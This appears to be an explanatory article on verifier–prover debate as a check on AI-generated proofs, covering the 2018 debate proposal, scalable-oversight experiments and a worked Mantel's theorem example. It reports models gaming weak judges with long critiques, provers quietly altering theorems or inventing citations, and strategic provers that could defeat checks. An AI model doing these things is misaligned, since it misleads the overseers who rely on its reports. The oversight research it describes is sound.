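# Multi-round debate between a verifier and a reasoner as a check on AI-generated claims

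## What a debate between a verifier and a reasoner is

A debate between a verifier and a reasoner is a procedure for checking a claim made by an AI model. One model, the reasoner, states the claim and defends it. The verifier, which is a second model or a person, questions single steps of the defence, asks for more detail where a step looks weak, and finally accepts or rejects the claim. The claim is usually mathematical, partly because models now produce many mathematical arguments, and partly because a theorem is either true or not, so researchers can count the verifier's mistakes. The procedure draws on the interactive proof, which computer scientists defined in the 1980s as a dialogue between a powerful prover and a limited verifier. It also draws on AI debate, a 2018 proposal from OpenAI for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

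### More proofs than readers

A language model can write a long derivation much faster than a specialist can read it, and a wrong derivation looks like a right one, with the same notation and the same progression from lemma to lemma. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were still unverified at release. Within days, three were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. Owning the model does not seem to make errors in its proofs much easier to spot. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a test. OpenAI's staff first thought the attempt on the second problem was likely correct, but changed their minds after the organisers' commentary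 and further analysis by other mathematicians.

Other batches have held up better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced in August 2026, and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in a principal result. But those ten came with formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. An argument in ordinary mathematical English needs a reader, and readers are scarce. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) points out that AI makes papers easy to produce, while refereeing them still takes a lot of work. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of manuscripts uses up the attention this requires.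 On that view, a machine that checks proofs can save readers some wasted time, but people still have to read the proofs.

One case suggests that having another model read a proof may not be enough to catch its errors. Liu describes a number theory manuscript that three leading AI systems reviewed over twelve rounds without finding anything wrong. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes possible errors and another tests whether they are real, then found an error while running on an older model. Liu reports being part of the group behind OSVerify, and a single manuscript is not enough to estimate an error rate. Still, the case makes it plausible that how a checker questions a proof matters, as well as how strong the checker is.

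### The roles, and two ways to be wrong

Papers use different names for these roles. The model that states and defends the claim is called the reasoner, solver, proposer or generator, and in theoretical work the *prover*. A *verifier* questions this model and also gives the verdict. A *critic* may ask the same questions but leaves the verdict to someone else, often a *judge*, who is a separate and usually weaker person or model that reads the exchange. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes a mathematician's everyday version, which is to give a promising argument to two or three other models, ask them what is wrong with it, and then read it critically oneself. Here the models are critics and Idrissi is the judge.

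A checking procedure is *sound* if it rejects false claims, with at most a stated probability of error. It is *complete* if it accepts true claims that a prover honestly defends. Accepting a false claim is called a false acceptance, and rejecting a true one is called a false rejection. A procedure needs both properties to be useful, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness must hold whatever the prover does, including lying, whereas completeness only has to hold when the prover is honest.

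Asking more questions makes the verifier more likely to reject false claims, but also more likely to reject true ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyze this tradeoff in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* for a human verifier who can make mistakes and who rejects a claim after a single failed check. Suppose each check lets a false claim through half the time, independently of the others. Ten checks then let it through about once in a thousand attempts. Now suppose that, for a true claim, the prover answers badly or the verifier misjudges a good answer in 2% of rounds. After ten rounds, the true claim is accepted only about 82% of the time.

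The weak point in such calculations is the assumed "half the time". Zhang and colleagues give an example where such a figure does exist. A conference organiser looks for conflicts in a schedule by checking one of its J requirements, chosen at random. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the model that made the schedule argues. We have no comparable figure for a verifier that reads a proof in English and picks the step it finds most suspicious. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), which builds a question-and-answer procedure of this kind from off-the-shelf language models, acknowledges that such models miss valid objections and raise spurious ones, so the formal guarantees do not carry over and experimenters have to measure how well the verdict separates right answers from wrong ones.

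### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from a different worry. Developers often train AI systems on human judgments of their behavior, which fails once the task is too hard for a person to judge. They proposed a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on what they call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, honesty is the best strategy for both agents. They treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

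Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that they can't go to Bali because the passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Neither lists all the considerations for and against each place. Instead, they follow a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments. Because each has an incentive to pick its strongest reply, the outcome of that line is evidence about the whole tree. In theory, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. The reasoning works only if nobody changes the subject. If Alice answered Bali with "no, Hawaii", she should lose, because Bali was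 a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice names a lemma as the first mistake, and Bob explains which earlier results it follows from. They narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check without understanding its terms. Alice cannot switch to another lemma because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues concede that this will leave readers uneasy, since one agent might slip in a step that looks logical but has a flaw the other agent misses.

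The proposal included a small pilot experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate game, an honest player and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels to this judge. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. That is a large gain, but the players could only reveal real pixels, whereas a debater using words can make up evidence.

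Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) later tested debate with real arguments and human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments involved 507 people and covered little-known scientific and technical topics. Reading a debate between two AI models raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. *Consultancy*, the comparison condition in which one model argues for its answer and no critic replies, did not raise it. When weaker AI models judged, debate helped some and hurt others. The results support the central claim for human judges, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

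### How the two designs differ

| | The 2018 proposal | Verifier and prover |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Two rivals, each with an answer | One side defends, the other asks |
| Verdict | An outside human judge | Usually the verifier |
| Changing position | Counts as defeat | The prover may revise |
| Main purpose | A training signal | A check when a model produces an answer |
| Relative strength | Rivals about equal, judge weaker | Verifier often weaker than the prover |

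A questioner, unlike a rival, doesn't need to bring its own answer. This makes its job easier, because asking how step four follows from step three takes less work than solving the problem. But in the vacation example, a verifier who asked Alice to justify Alaska could hear any number of true things about Alaska and never learn that Bali was an option. This is probably less of a problem in mathematics, where a theorem doesn't have to be compared with alternatives, but questioning can still miss a counterexample if nobody looks for one.

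Zhang and colleagues point out that a person questioning one model is in effect running a consultancy. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look weaker than it is. When they let the prover argue for its own answer, debate still beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models they tried. Zhang and colleagues address the weakness of consultancy by letting only passed checks with a known chance of catching a false claim count towards acceptance, so the prover gains nothing from eloquence. This would remove the main danger of consultancy where such checks exist.

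A critic that must persuade a judge can win by persuasion alone. Letting the verifier, who asks the questions, also give the verdict avoids this problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost every problem, right or wrong, because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers had to impose a word limit. However, when the verifier gives the verdict, there is no judge to catch its mistakes. If it fails to think of an objection, or mistakes a confident reply for a good one, the wrong claim passes.

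The rule about changing position matters in mathematics because people with a correct theorem often give a faulty proof of some lemma and then repair it. A rule that punished every repair would reject many true claims. But the MNIST pilot by Irving and colleagues suggests how much leniency can help a dishonest player. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, and any wrong guess by the judge counted as the liar's win, the honest player's success fell from 88.9% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 85.2% to 59.7% with four. A prover that may keep revising has a similar freedom. Even without being dishonest, it can keep patching until the verifier runs out of objections, whether or not it is right. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues hold the claim fixed and let the prover add only supporting detail. Sedoc and colleagues allow a change of answer, but report with high confidence only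 answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed.

Designs also differ in when the debate takes place. In the 2018 design, debate is mainly a way to train a better model, and after training the agents can simply state their answers. If this works, every later answer benefits without a new debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list the demanding conditions a developer would have to show were met: that training got close to the best possible play, that the model was not holding back strategies that would have earned it more reward, that the human judgments were good enough, and that neither side could win with an obfuscated argument, a long one whose flaw nobody can locate. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case for this. The results of Kenton and colleagues a year later are encouraging on a narrower point,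 since in their runs the solver learned to fool the judge more slowly when a critic took part.

An exchange held when the model answers avoids these conditions. It works with existing models and yields evidence about the specific claim someone wants to rely on. However, it requires several extra model calls per claim and gives the prover no incentive to be honest. Sedoc and colleagues say that their procedure assumes the prover is defending its genuine best answer, and that a strategic prover could defeat it.

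The last difference is the relative strength of the two sides. The 2018 design needs rivals of about equal ability, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Having one model play both sides meets this need. A verifier, however, is often a smaller model than the prover, or a person with limited time. This limits the compute or time the check takes, and people most want a check when the verifier is weaker than the prover. But a weak verifier has no ally as strong as the prover to point out what it has missed.

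### What "multi-agent debate" means

In a third procedure, multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) defines this as an iterative search for consensus, often among copies of one model. No model is assigned to defend or attack a claim, and the output is whatever the group agrees on or votes for. Elasky and colleagues distinguish it from debate before a judge for this reason.

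*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites two conflicting theoretical results on whether discussion helps. In one, discussion converges on the truth if a correct answer is present at the start. In the other, identical agents that share information equally gain nothing on average, because each is as likely to talk another out of the right answer as into it. Agreement is also poor evidence when the participants tend to make the same mistakes, so Idrissi refuses to treat it as a vote. Sedoc and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 discuss each of 198 graduate-level science questions for two rounds. The copies ended in agreement on 95% of the questions, and about one in seven of the agreed answers was wrong.

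## How the exchange runs, round by round

Copies of one model can agree on a wrong answer, so Sedoc and colleagues looked for a signal other than agreement. In their procedure, called prover-verifier deliberation, an answer gets high confidence when the first model can defend it against questions from a second. They built it for multiple-choice science questions, so it is simpler than a check on a long proof would have to be. But they published every step and prompt, and other researchers' systems for proofs mostly vary the same few parts.

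### The protocol in full

The prover chooses an answer and supports it with one sentence on why it is right, a list of three to five sub-claims, and a short paragraph of reasoning. A *sub-claim* is a separately checkable statement on which the conclusion rests. The verifier reads all this and returns ACCEPT, REJECT or CHALLENGE. A *challenge* is a question aimed at one sub-claim, which the prover must answer before the exchange goes on. The verifier has to pick the single sub-claim it finds weakest. The whole procedure runs like this:

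1. The prover gives its answer, sub-claims and reasoning.
2. The verifier reads the exchange so far and returns a verdict.
3. On REJECT, which requires a logical flaw, a factual error or a contradiction, the attempt ends.
4. On CHALLENGE, the prover receives the question and the sub-claim it concerns. It justifies the sub-claim in more depth or corrects a mistake, and it may change its answer. The verifier then takes another turn.
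5. If the verifier is still challenging on its last permitted turn (the twelfth, in the main experiments), the attempt counts as rejected.
6. On ACCEPT, the program looks at whether the prover ever changed its answer. If it never did, the procedure stops and reports the answer with high confidence.
7. After a rejection, or an acceptance that followed a change of answer, the prover starts afresh with a short summary of the failed attempts, as long as any attempts remain.
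8. When no attempts remain, the program takes a majority vote over the final answers of all attempts and reports the winner without high confidence.

Most configurations allowed only one attempt, which makes the vote trivial. The most compute-intensive one allowed six. An attempt that ends on the verifier's t-th turn takes 2t model calls, so an immediate acceptance takes two calls and an attempt that runs to the limit takes 24.

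Only unchanged answers earn high confidence, because a prover that changes its answer under questioning was probably unsure to begin with. Sedoc and colleagues also keep separate conversation histories for the verifier and the prover. The verifier sees the prover's answer, sub-claims and reasoning paragraph, but not the private chain of thought behind them. The prover sees each challenge but not the verifier's reasons for making it, which should make it harder for the prover to tailor its replies to what this verifier tends to accept.

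Sedoc and colleagues print one complete exchange. The question is how to design a quick test kit during an outbreak of a retrovirus, a virus whose genes are made of RNA. The prover chose the option of copying the RNA into DNA, sequencing the DNA, and then developing a real-time PCR test. One of its sub-claims was that RNA must be copied into DNA before sequencing. The verifier objected that some modern machines read RNA directly, and asked why copying was mandatory. The prover conceded that direct sequencing exists, but replied that copying is the standard, validated method in clinical work. The verifier accepted this reply, and the prover's answer was correct.

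The challenge was correct, because the original sub-claim was false. The program still counts the result as accepted without change because it compares only the letter of the chosen option. A multiple-choice format keeps the main claim fixed without extra work, but in mathematics the prover often writes the claim, and someone has to decide how much rewording makes it a different claim.

ACCEPT also needs a stricter definition when the claim is a proof. Sedoc and colleagues ask that every sub-claim be specific, verifiable and consistent with the others, and their prompt adds that the reasoning must be sound. Sound reasoning can be most of the difficulty in a proof, because several true lemmas may still not imply the theorem. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system that writes and checks proofs for open problems, makes the prover lay out its argument as a tree with the theorem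 at the root. The verifier then checks that each set of subgoals implies the goal above it and that the proof leaves no subgoal unresolved.

### What verifiers ask

Most published prompts for checking proofs call for a full report instead of one question at a time, but the individual checks would work equally well as challenges. In several systems, another component gives the final verdict, so the questioner only criticizes.

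The challenge that takes the least work is to try a small or extreme case. In *ODSA*, a system in which one model directs several others, Meng and Zhang (2026) tell the verifier to assume that the proposed answer is wrong and look for the reason. The verifier should substitute the answer back into the problem, try to build a counterexample, and test boundary and degenerate cases. One failed case disproves a general statement, so a challenge like this can end the argument in a line. The counterexample needs checking too. The review prompt in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which evaluates models on randomly sampled research conjectures, requires the reviewer to confirm that a counterexample satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion. Without that rule, a reviewer could wrongly reject a theorem about triangle-free graphs because it fails for a graph that contains a triangle.

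A verifier can also recompute a formula. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) classify wrong calculations as critical errors, along with logical fallacies such as inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. After finding a critical error, their verifier skips the steps that depend on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases in a proof by cases.

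Asking where a proof uses a hypothesis can expose two opposite faults. An argument that never uses a hypothesis the theorem needs must contain a mistake, because it would also prove the theorem without that hypothesis, which is false. The published prompts concentrate on the other fault, in which the argument relies on an assumption that was not given. In *TCSAlgBench*, a benchmark of 398 theorems from theoretical computer science, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) forbid the prover to add unstated assumptions, such as that a function is convex or a set is finite. If the theorem seems to need such a condition, the prover must report a gap in the problem.

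The verifier also checks quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"). When a claim covers any member of a class, Yang and colleagues require the verifier to check the whole class, not just its well-behaved members. In early experiments with *QED*, models sometimes altered a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or proved only a special case, and presented the result as the original theorem. The proof itself could be flawless. The *QED* verifier therefore compares the original problem word by word with the statement actually proved, and automatically fails the proof if it finds any discrepancy.

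Citations need a separate check because models invent them. *QED* uses a five-part check: the link to the source must work, the title and authors must match, the cited theorem must appear where the prover says it does, its wording must match the source, and its conditions must hold where the prover applies it. When An and colleagues turned this check off in a test, one proof relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes.

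Models tend to write out easy steps at length and pass over the hard one with "clearly", so the prover must mark its hardest original steps and spell them out in full. The verifier looks for hard steps that the prover left unmarked and routine ones that it inflated.

Finally, the verifier can ask for an example. The example serves as a *witness*, a concrete object that settles a claim once someone checks it, and sometimes a program can do the checking. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, uses programs to test whether a submitted construction has the required properties. The written proof has to be assessed separately, because it can be incomplete even when the construction is valid.

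### What the prover can reply

If the step is sound but too brief, the prover can justify it. Sedoc and colleagues instruct the prover to add detail only on the challenged sub-claim, which keeps the verifier's next task small.

If the challenge exposes a mistake, the prover can repair the step, though it may be hard to tell how much of the proof the mistake affects. An and colleagues saw models abandon a strategy at the first difficult step and move from one plan to the next without finishing any. They added a component that reads the failed checks and chooses between revising the proof under the same plan, changing the plan, and starting again, with a limit on each. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure in *ProofCouncil*, a system in which an author model revises a proof in response to a critic. The author model often kept patching one issue while the proof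 as a whole got no nearer to completion.

The prover can also weaken the claim. Huang and Yang encourage this when the alternative is to disguise a gap. For an optimisation problem, their solver may report a proven upper bound without showing that the bound can be reached. The solver labels this result as partial, which distinguishes it from the altered theorems that An and colleagues caught.

After each failed attempt, Yang and colleagues send the prover a message asking it either to revise the argument to address every objection or to concede that the argument cannot be saved. If the prover concludes that the statement is false, it must concede and recommend an attempt at disproof. It may not submit a counterexample as the proof.

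Neither choice fits well when the objection is wrong, because the prover may "fix" a correct step or drop a correct proof. In Huang and Yang's system, an optional review removes mistaken objections from the verifier's report, and a solver that disagrees with a remaining objection can rewrite the passage to prevent the misunderstanding. Meng and Zhang tell their directing model to treat a verifier's objection as a rival opinion and compare both sides before deciding. The protocol of Sedoc and colleagues has no such step, but its rule about unchanged answers gives some protection, because an attempt in which the prover abandons the right answer after a bad objection cannot produce a high-confidence report.

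### A constructed example

The following exchange is an invented example. A graph is a collection of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. Three vertices with an edge between every two of them form a triangle. The prover claims that a graph with n vertices and no triangle has at most n²/4 edges, and that for every n some triangle-free graph has exactly that many.

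The verifier starts with a small case, n = 5, where the formula gives 6.25. A graph must have a whole number of edges, so this refutes the second half of the claim. The first half may still be true, since it only requires at most 6.25 edges. A verifier that tried only n = 4 would have missed the error, because the formula gives exactly 4, which a square achieves. The prover keeps its upper bound but revises the maximum to the integer part of n²/4, which is 6 for n = 5.

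Nobody has yet shown that a triangle-free graph on five vertices can have six edges, so the verifier asks for one. The prover offers K(2,3), which has two vertices on one side, three on the other, and an edge between every pair on opposite sides, for a total of 2 × 3 = 6 edges. Any three vertices include two from the same side, and those two have no edge between them, so there is no triangle. This example proves that six edges are possible, but it doesn't rule out seven or settle the question for other numbers of vertices.

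The prover now turns to the upper bound. Its argument uses the degree d(v) of a vertex v, which is the number of edges that end there. An intermediate formula states that the sum of d(u) + d(v) over all edges uv equals the sum of d(v)² over all vertices v. The verifier challenges the formula and asks the prover to compute both sides for K(2,3). Each of the six edges joins a vertex of degree 3 to a vertex of degree 2 and contributes 5, so the left side is 30. On the right side, the two vertices of degree 3 contribute 9 each and the three of degree 2 contribute 4 each, which also gives 30.

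The test would have exposed a missing factor of two, but passing it does not prove the formula. The false formula "the left side always equals nm", where m is the number of edges, also passes, since 5 × 6 is 30. It fails on a path of four vertices, where the left side is 10 and nm is 12. So the verifier asks why the prover's formula holds in general. The prover answers that each vertex v adds d(v) to the left side once for every edge that ends there. There are d(v) such edges, so v contributes d(v)² in total, which proves the formula for every graph.

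It also prompts the next question. If the formula holds for every graph, where does the proof use the absence of triangles? The prover replies that when an edge runs between u and v, no third vertex can be a neighbour of both, because the three would form a triangle. The neighbours of u and the neighbours of v are therefore separate groups among the n vertices, and d(u) + d(v) is at most n. Adding this up over all m edges gives at most nm. For the other side of the estimate, the degrees add up to 2m, since each edge has two ends. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of n numbers with sum 2m add up to at least (2m)²/n. Together:

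4m²/n ≤ sum of d(v)² ≤ nm

For a graph with at least one edge, dividing by m and rearranging gives m ≤ n²/4. A graph with no edges also satisfies this bound. Since m is a whole number, it is at most the integer part of n²/4. This round establishes the upper bound for every n, which rules out seven edges on five vertices.

The prover said "for every n" but has shown a graph only for n = 5. When the verifier points this out, the prover divides the n vertices into two groups as equal in size as possible and draws every edge between the groups. This graph has no triangle, for the same reason as before. It has n²/4 edges when n is even and (n² − 1)/4 when n is odd, which is the integer part of n²/4 in both cases. The verifier can now accept the revised claim, which is known as Mantel's theorem.

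Under the rules of Sedoc and colleagues, this exchange would not produce a high-confidence report, because the prover changed its answer after the first challenge. A second attempt that began with the integer part could produce one. The rule seems too harsh for mathematics, where a complete proof of the corrected claim matters more than the prover's opening mistake. It makes sense for multiple-choice questions, where the verifier usually gets a plausible case but no proof.

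### How strict the verifier is by default

A designer has to decide what an unsure verifier should do. Sedoc and colleagues wrote two versions of their verifier prompt. The standard one discourages unnecessary challenges because they use up the turn limit. The stricter one makes CHALLENGE the default and allows ACCEPT only when the verifier is highly confident that the reasoning is airtight. Yang and colleagues go further by requiring their verifier to reject whenever it doubts a step the proof depends on, even if it considers the problem minor.

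The verifier in *TCS-BENCH* (2026), another benchmark in theoretical computer science, is more lenient. It accepts omissions that are normal in published papers, such as "the rest follows by simple algebra", but rejects critical gaps and errors. It also receives a correct proof for comparison. No one has such a proof for an open problem, so leniency is presumably riskier there.

A verifier that rejects whenever in doubt doesn't distinguish between finding an error and failing to confirm a step. The system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) does. It divides the proof into minimal steps and leaves each one OPEN until the verifier has a proof or a precise source for everything the step uses. It marks a step FLAWED only when it can show the flaw. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* has a similar verdict for whole proofs, INCONCLUSIVE, which the reviewer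 is not allowed to choose merely because the proof is difficult. This seems more helpful than a bare rejection for someone deciding what to do with a failed proof, because an open step needs more detail and a flawed one needs a repair.

The voting rule also affects how strict the check is. Huang and Yang run their verifier five times and accept a proof only if it passes every time, whereas *TCS-BENCH* requires three favourable votes out of four. Suppose that a single run passes a correct proof 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, and that the runs are independent. Requiring all five passes would accept 59% of correct proofs and 3% of flawed ones. Requiring three out of four would accept 95% of correct proofs and 31% of flawed ones. Runs of the same model are likely to share oversights, so five passes will probably give less protection than this calculation suggests.

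### What the verifier sees

Designers mostly hide the prover's private reasoning from the verifier because, as An and colleagues explain, a model that has just produced an argument tends to approve it. In their early trials, this happened even when the same model checked the argument in a separate call, without access to its earlier reasoning. Their verifier now receives only the problem and the finished proof, and it can be a different model. Sedoc and colleagues had one model play both parts in a single response, and it always accepted its own argument unless they forced it to issue a challenge first.

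Meng and Zhang hide even more from the verifier. On short-answer questions, it sees the proposed answer but not the derivation, so a persuasive argument cannot mislead it. But it also cannot find the faulty step, and it has to solve the problem itself to confirm the answer, which gives up the main advantage of questioning.

Showing the verifier more than the finished proof may help, because a prover's notes can record a doubt or a failed attempt that the proof leaves out. The critic in *ProofCouncil* can read the author's research notes, and it normally remembers earlier rounds, so it can tell whether the author dealt with its objections. But that memory can also make the critic too easy to satisfy. Schmitt and colleagues replace the critic every three rounds, and also bring in a fresh one whenever the current critic accepts. On one research problem, the critic with a memory accepted seven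 successive drafts, and a fresh critic rejected each one. Human referees later found the solution incomplete. It therefore seems sensible to have one critic follow the repairs and another, with no memory of earlier rounds, read the result.

### Who decides when to stop

In the protocol of Sedoc and colleagues, an attempt ends when the verifier stops it, which it can do at any time, or when it reaches the turn limit. *ProofCouncil* returns a proof as solved only when the author marks it as ready and a fresh critic accepts it. In *QED*, a separate component decides based on the verification reports. Yang and colleagues separate the roles most completely. The critic's acceptance ends the discussion but doesn't affect the score. Three outside voters read only the problem and the final proof, and at least two must pass it. This prevents a prover from succeeding merely by persisting until the critic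 accepts its proof, but the voters can't ask questions.

A claim still in dispute when the rounds run out may be rejected or accepted, depending on the system. Sedoc and colleagues reject a claim if a challenge to it is unresolved on the last turn. Meng and Zhang let their directing model propose at most five answers for acceptance, and the fifth becomes final without verification. They wanted to prevent a verifier that disputes everything from keeping the process running forever. This is reasonable because their system has to return some answer. A procedure meant to certify proofs could not use the same rule, because a false claim would pass after the verifier had objected four times.

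In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, the exchange ends as soon as a lead model's confidence is high enough, with no verdict needed from the questioner. The lead model answers first, and the program checks the probabilities it assigned to the words of its final answer. Other models criticise the answer only if some part of it had a low probability or if the lead model's choice of words was unusually uncertain. This saves a great deal of computation on easy questions, but a wrong answer goes unchallenged if the lead model is confident in it.

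## Why the verifier asks for explicit constructions

When a prover claims that something exists, the verifier can ask to see it. This request draws on an idea from the 1950s, when logicians began to describe "there is" and "for all" as moves in a game between two players. If the claim is "there is an x", the player defending it must produce x. If it is "for all y", the other player picks y.

### Quantifiers as moves in a game

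Jaakko Hintikka gave the best-known version, building on a suggestion by Leon Henkin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* finds the idea already in C. S. Peirce, who in an 1898 lecture explained the difference between "every" and "some" by who chooses the object. Hintikka added rules for the other logical words. With the prover as defender and the verifier as challenger, they are:

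| Claim | Move | What the prover must then defend |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x with property A | The prover names an x | This x has A |
| Every y has property A | The verifier names a y | This y has A |
| A or B | The prover picks one | The one picked |
| A and B | The verifier picks one | The one picked |
| Not A | The players swap roles | Nothing: the verifier now defends A |

The game ends when it reaches a statement with no logical words, such as 11 = 6 + 5. Whoever is defending that statement wins if it is true. The original claim is true exactly when the prover has a winning strategy, meaning a rule for choosing moves that wins whatever the verifier does.

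Take the claim that every whole number from some point on is a sum of threes and fives. In symbols:

∃N ∀n ≥ N ∃a ∃b (n = 3a + 5b), where a and b are whole numbers and not negative.

The prover moves first and names N = 8. The verifier picks n = 11, and the prover answers a = 2, b = 1. Since 6 + 5 = 11, the prover wins this play. If the verifier had picked n = 100, the prover could have won with a = 30, b = 2.

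Suppose the prover had opened with N = 6. The verifier can win by picking 7, because neither 7 nor 7 − 5 is a multiple of 3. But if it picks 12, the prover answers with four threes and wins, although the sub-claim about N = 6 is false. A verifier choosing at random between 6 and 1,000 would pick 7 about once in a thousand tries. So the prover winning one play proves very little, and an exchange between two models is usually only one play or a handful.

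A proof has to supply the prover's strategy. Here the prover uses no fives if n is divisible by 3, one five if the remainder is 2, and two fives if the remainder is 1. From 8 upwards, the first number with remainder 2 is 8 and the first with remainder 1 is 10, so n is always large enough to subtract the fives. This rule is a Skolem function, meaning that it computes the prover's choice from the verifier's earlier choices. The verifier gets a proof by asking for the rule and checking it, since naming more values of n would only test the claim.

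The order of the moves matters as well. The prover's a and b may depend on n, but N may not, because the prover had to name it first. An argument that quietly lets N grow with n proves something much weaker. A verifier can expose this by insisting on a value for N before it mentions any n. (Each further alternation between "there is" and "for all" can also make a claim harder to decide, which complexity theory makes precise.)

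### Whether the prover may name a second example

Hintikka's game assumes that the players can look up whether the final plain statement is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes a different game, designed by Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz, in which there are no facts to look up. The defender may assert a plain statement only if the challenger has already asserted it, so the defender has to win with what the challenger concedes. This seems closer to the position of a verifier reading a proof, which often can't look up whether a lemma is true and has to work from what it already accepts.

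Lorenzen and Lorenz's game also has a rule about second attempts. In the original version, the defender may answer each challenge only once, and must answer the latest one first. Take "A or not A". The defender can't assert A, since the challenger hasn't, and so chooses "not A". The challenger attacks by asserting A. The defender could now win by going back and choosing A, but the rule forbids a second answer, so the defender loses. If the rule allows a second answer, the defender wins. The original rule gives constructive logic, in which a proof of existence has to provide an example, while allowing second answers gives the classical logic that most mathematicians use.

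This difference matters in a standard textbook proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The prover offers √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, the prover is done. If the verifier objects that it is irrational, the prover raises it to the power √2, which gives √2² = 2. One of the two examples must work, and the prover never has to know which. Mathematicians accept this proof, but a verifier that holds the prover to its first example would reject it. A rule against changing position may guard against evasive provers, but it can also rule out valid classical reasoning.

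### The Skeptic who also wants a good proof

Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues*, argues that Lorenzen's and Hintikka's games both fail as accounts of what deduction is. *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction* (2015) sketches the alternative, in which a proof is a "semi-adversarial" dialogue. Prover wants to establish a conclusion and Skeptic wants to block it, but their opposition is limited because both gain from a correct and clear proof. Skeptic can grant premises, offer a counterexample to a step, or ask for clarification when a step is too quick.

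The last of these moves, the request for clarification, is needed because counterexamples alone can't force Prover to show its work. Suppose Prover gets Skeptic to grant the basic axioms of number theory and then states Fermat's Last Theorem as the next line. The theorem is true, so Skeptic will never find a counterexample, but Prover has proved nothing. A player who only wants to win would take leaps like this whenever possible. A request for clarification makes Prover break the leap into steps small enough to be convincing.

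On this account, a written proof is such a dialogue with Skeptic's questions answered in advance. *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, which contains the chapter, also describes real mathematicians in the two roles. One example is a failed proof that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. Inconsistency is an existence claim, and its witness would be a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms, which a program could check line by line.

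### Checking constructions by program

Once the prover supplies a witness, part of the check becomes a calculation. For *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) read about 3,500 competition problems and kept 126 that asked for an object or that they could adapt to ask for one. For each, they wrote a short program to test whether a proposed object qualifies. One problem asks for a 4 × 4 board filled with the numbers 1 to 16 that has exactly 25 "uphill paths". Each path starts at a number smaller than all its neighbours and moves through adjacent cells to ever larger numbers. The program checks the board's size and that every number appears, then counts the paths. It never reads the model's argument, so a confident tone cannot affect the result.

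In another benchmark, Omni-MATH, the accepted answer to the general version of this problem had been the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 25 for n = 4. A model can guess a formula from a few small cases much more easily than it can guess a valid board.

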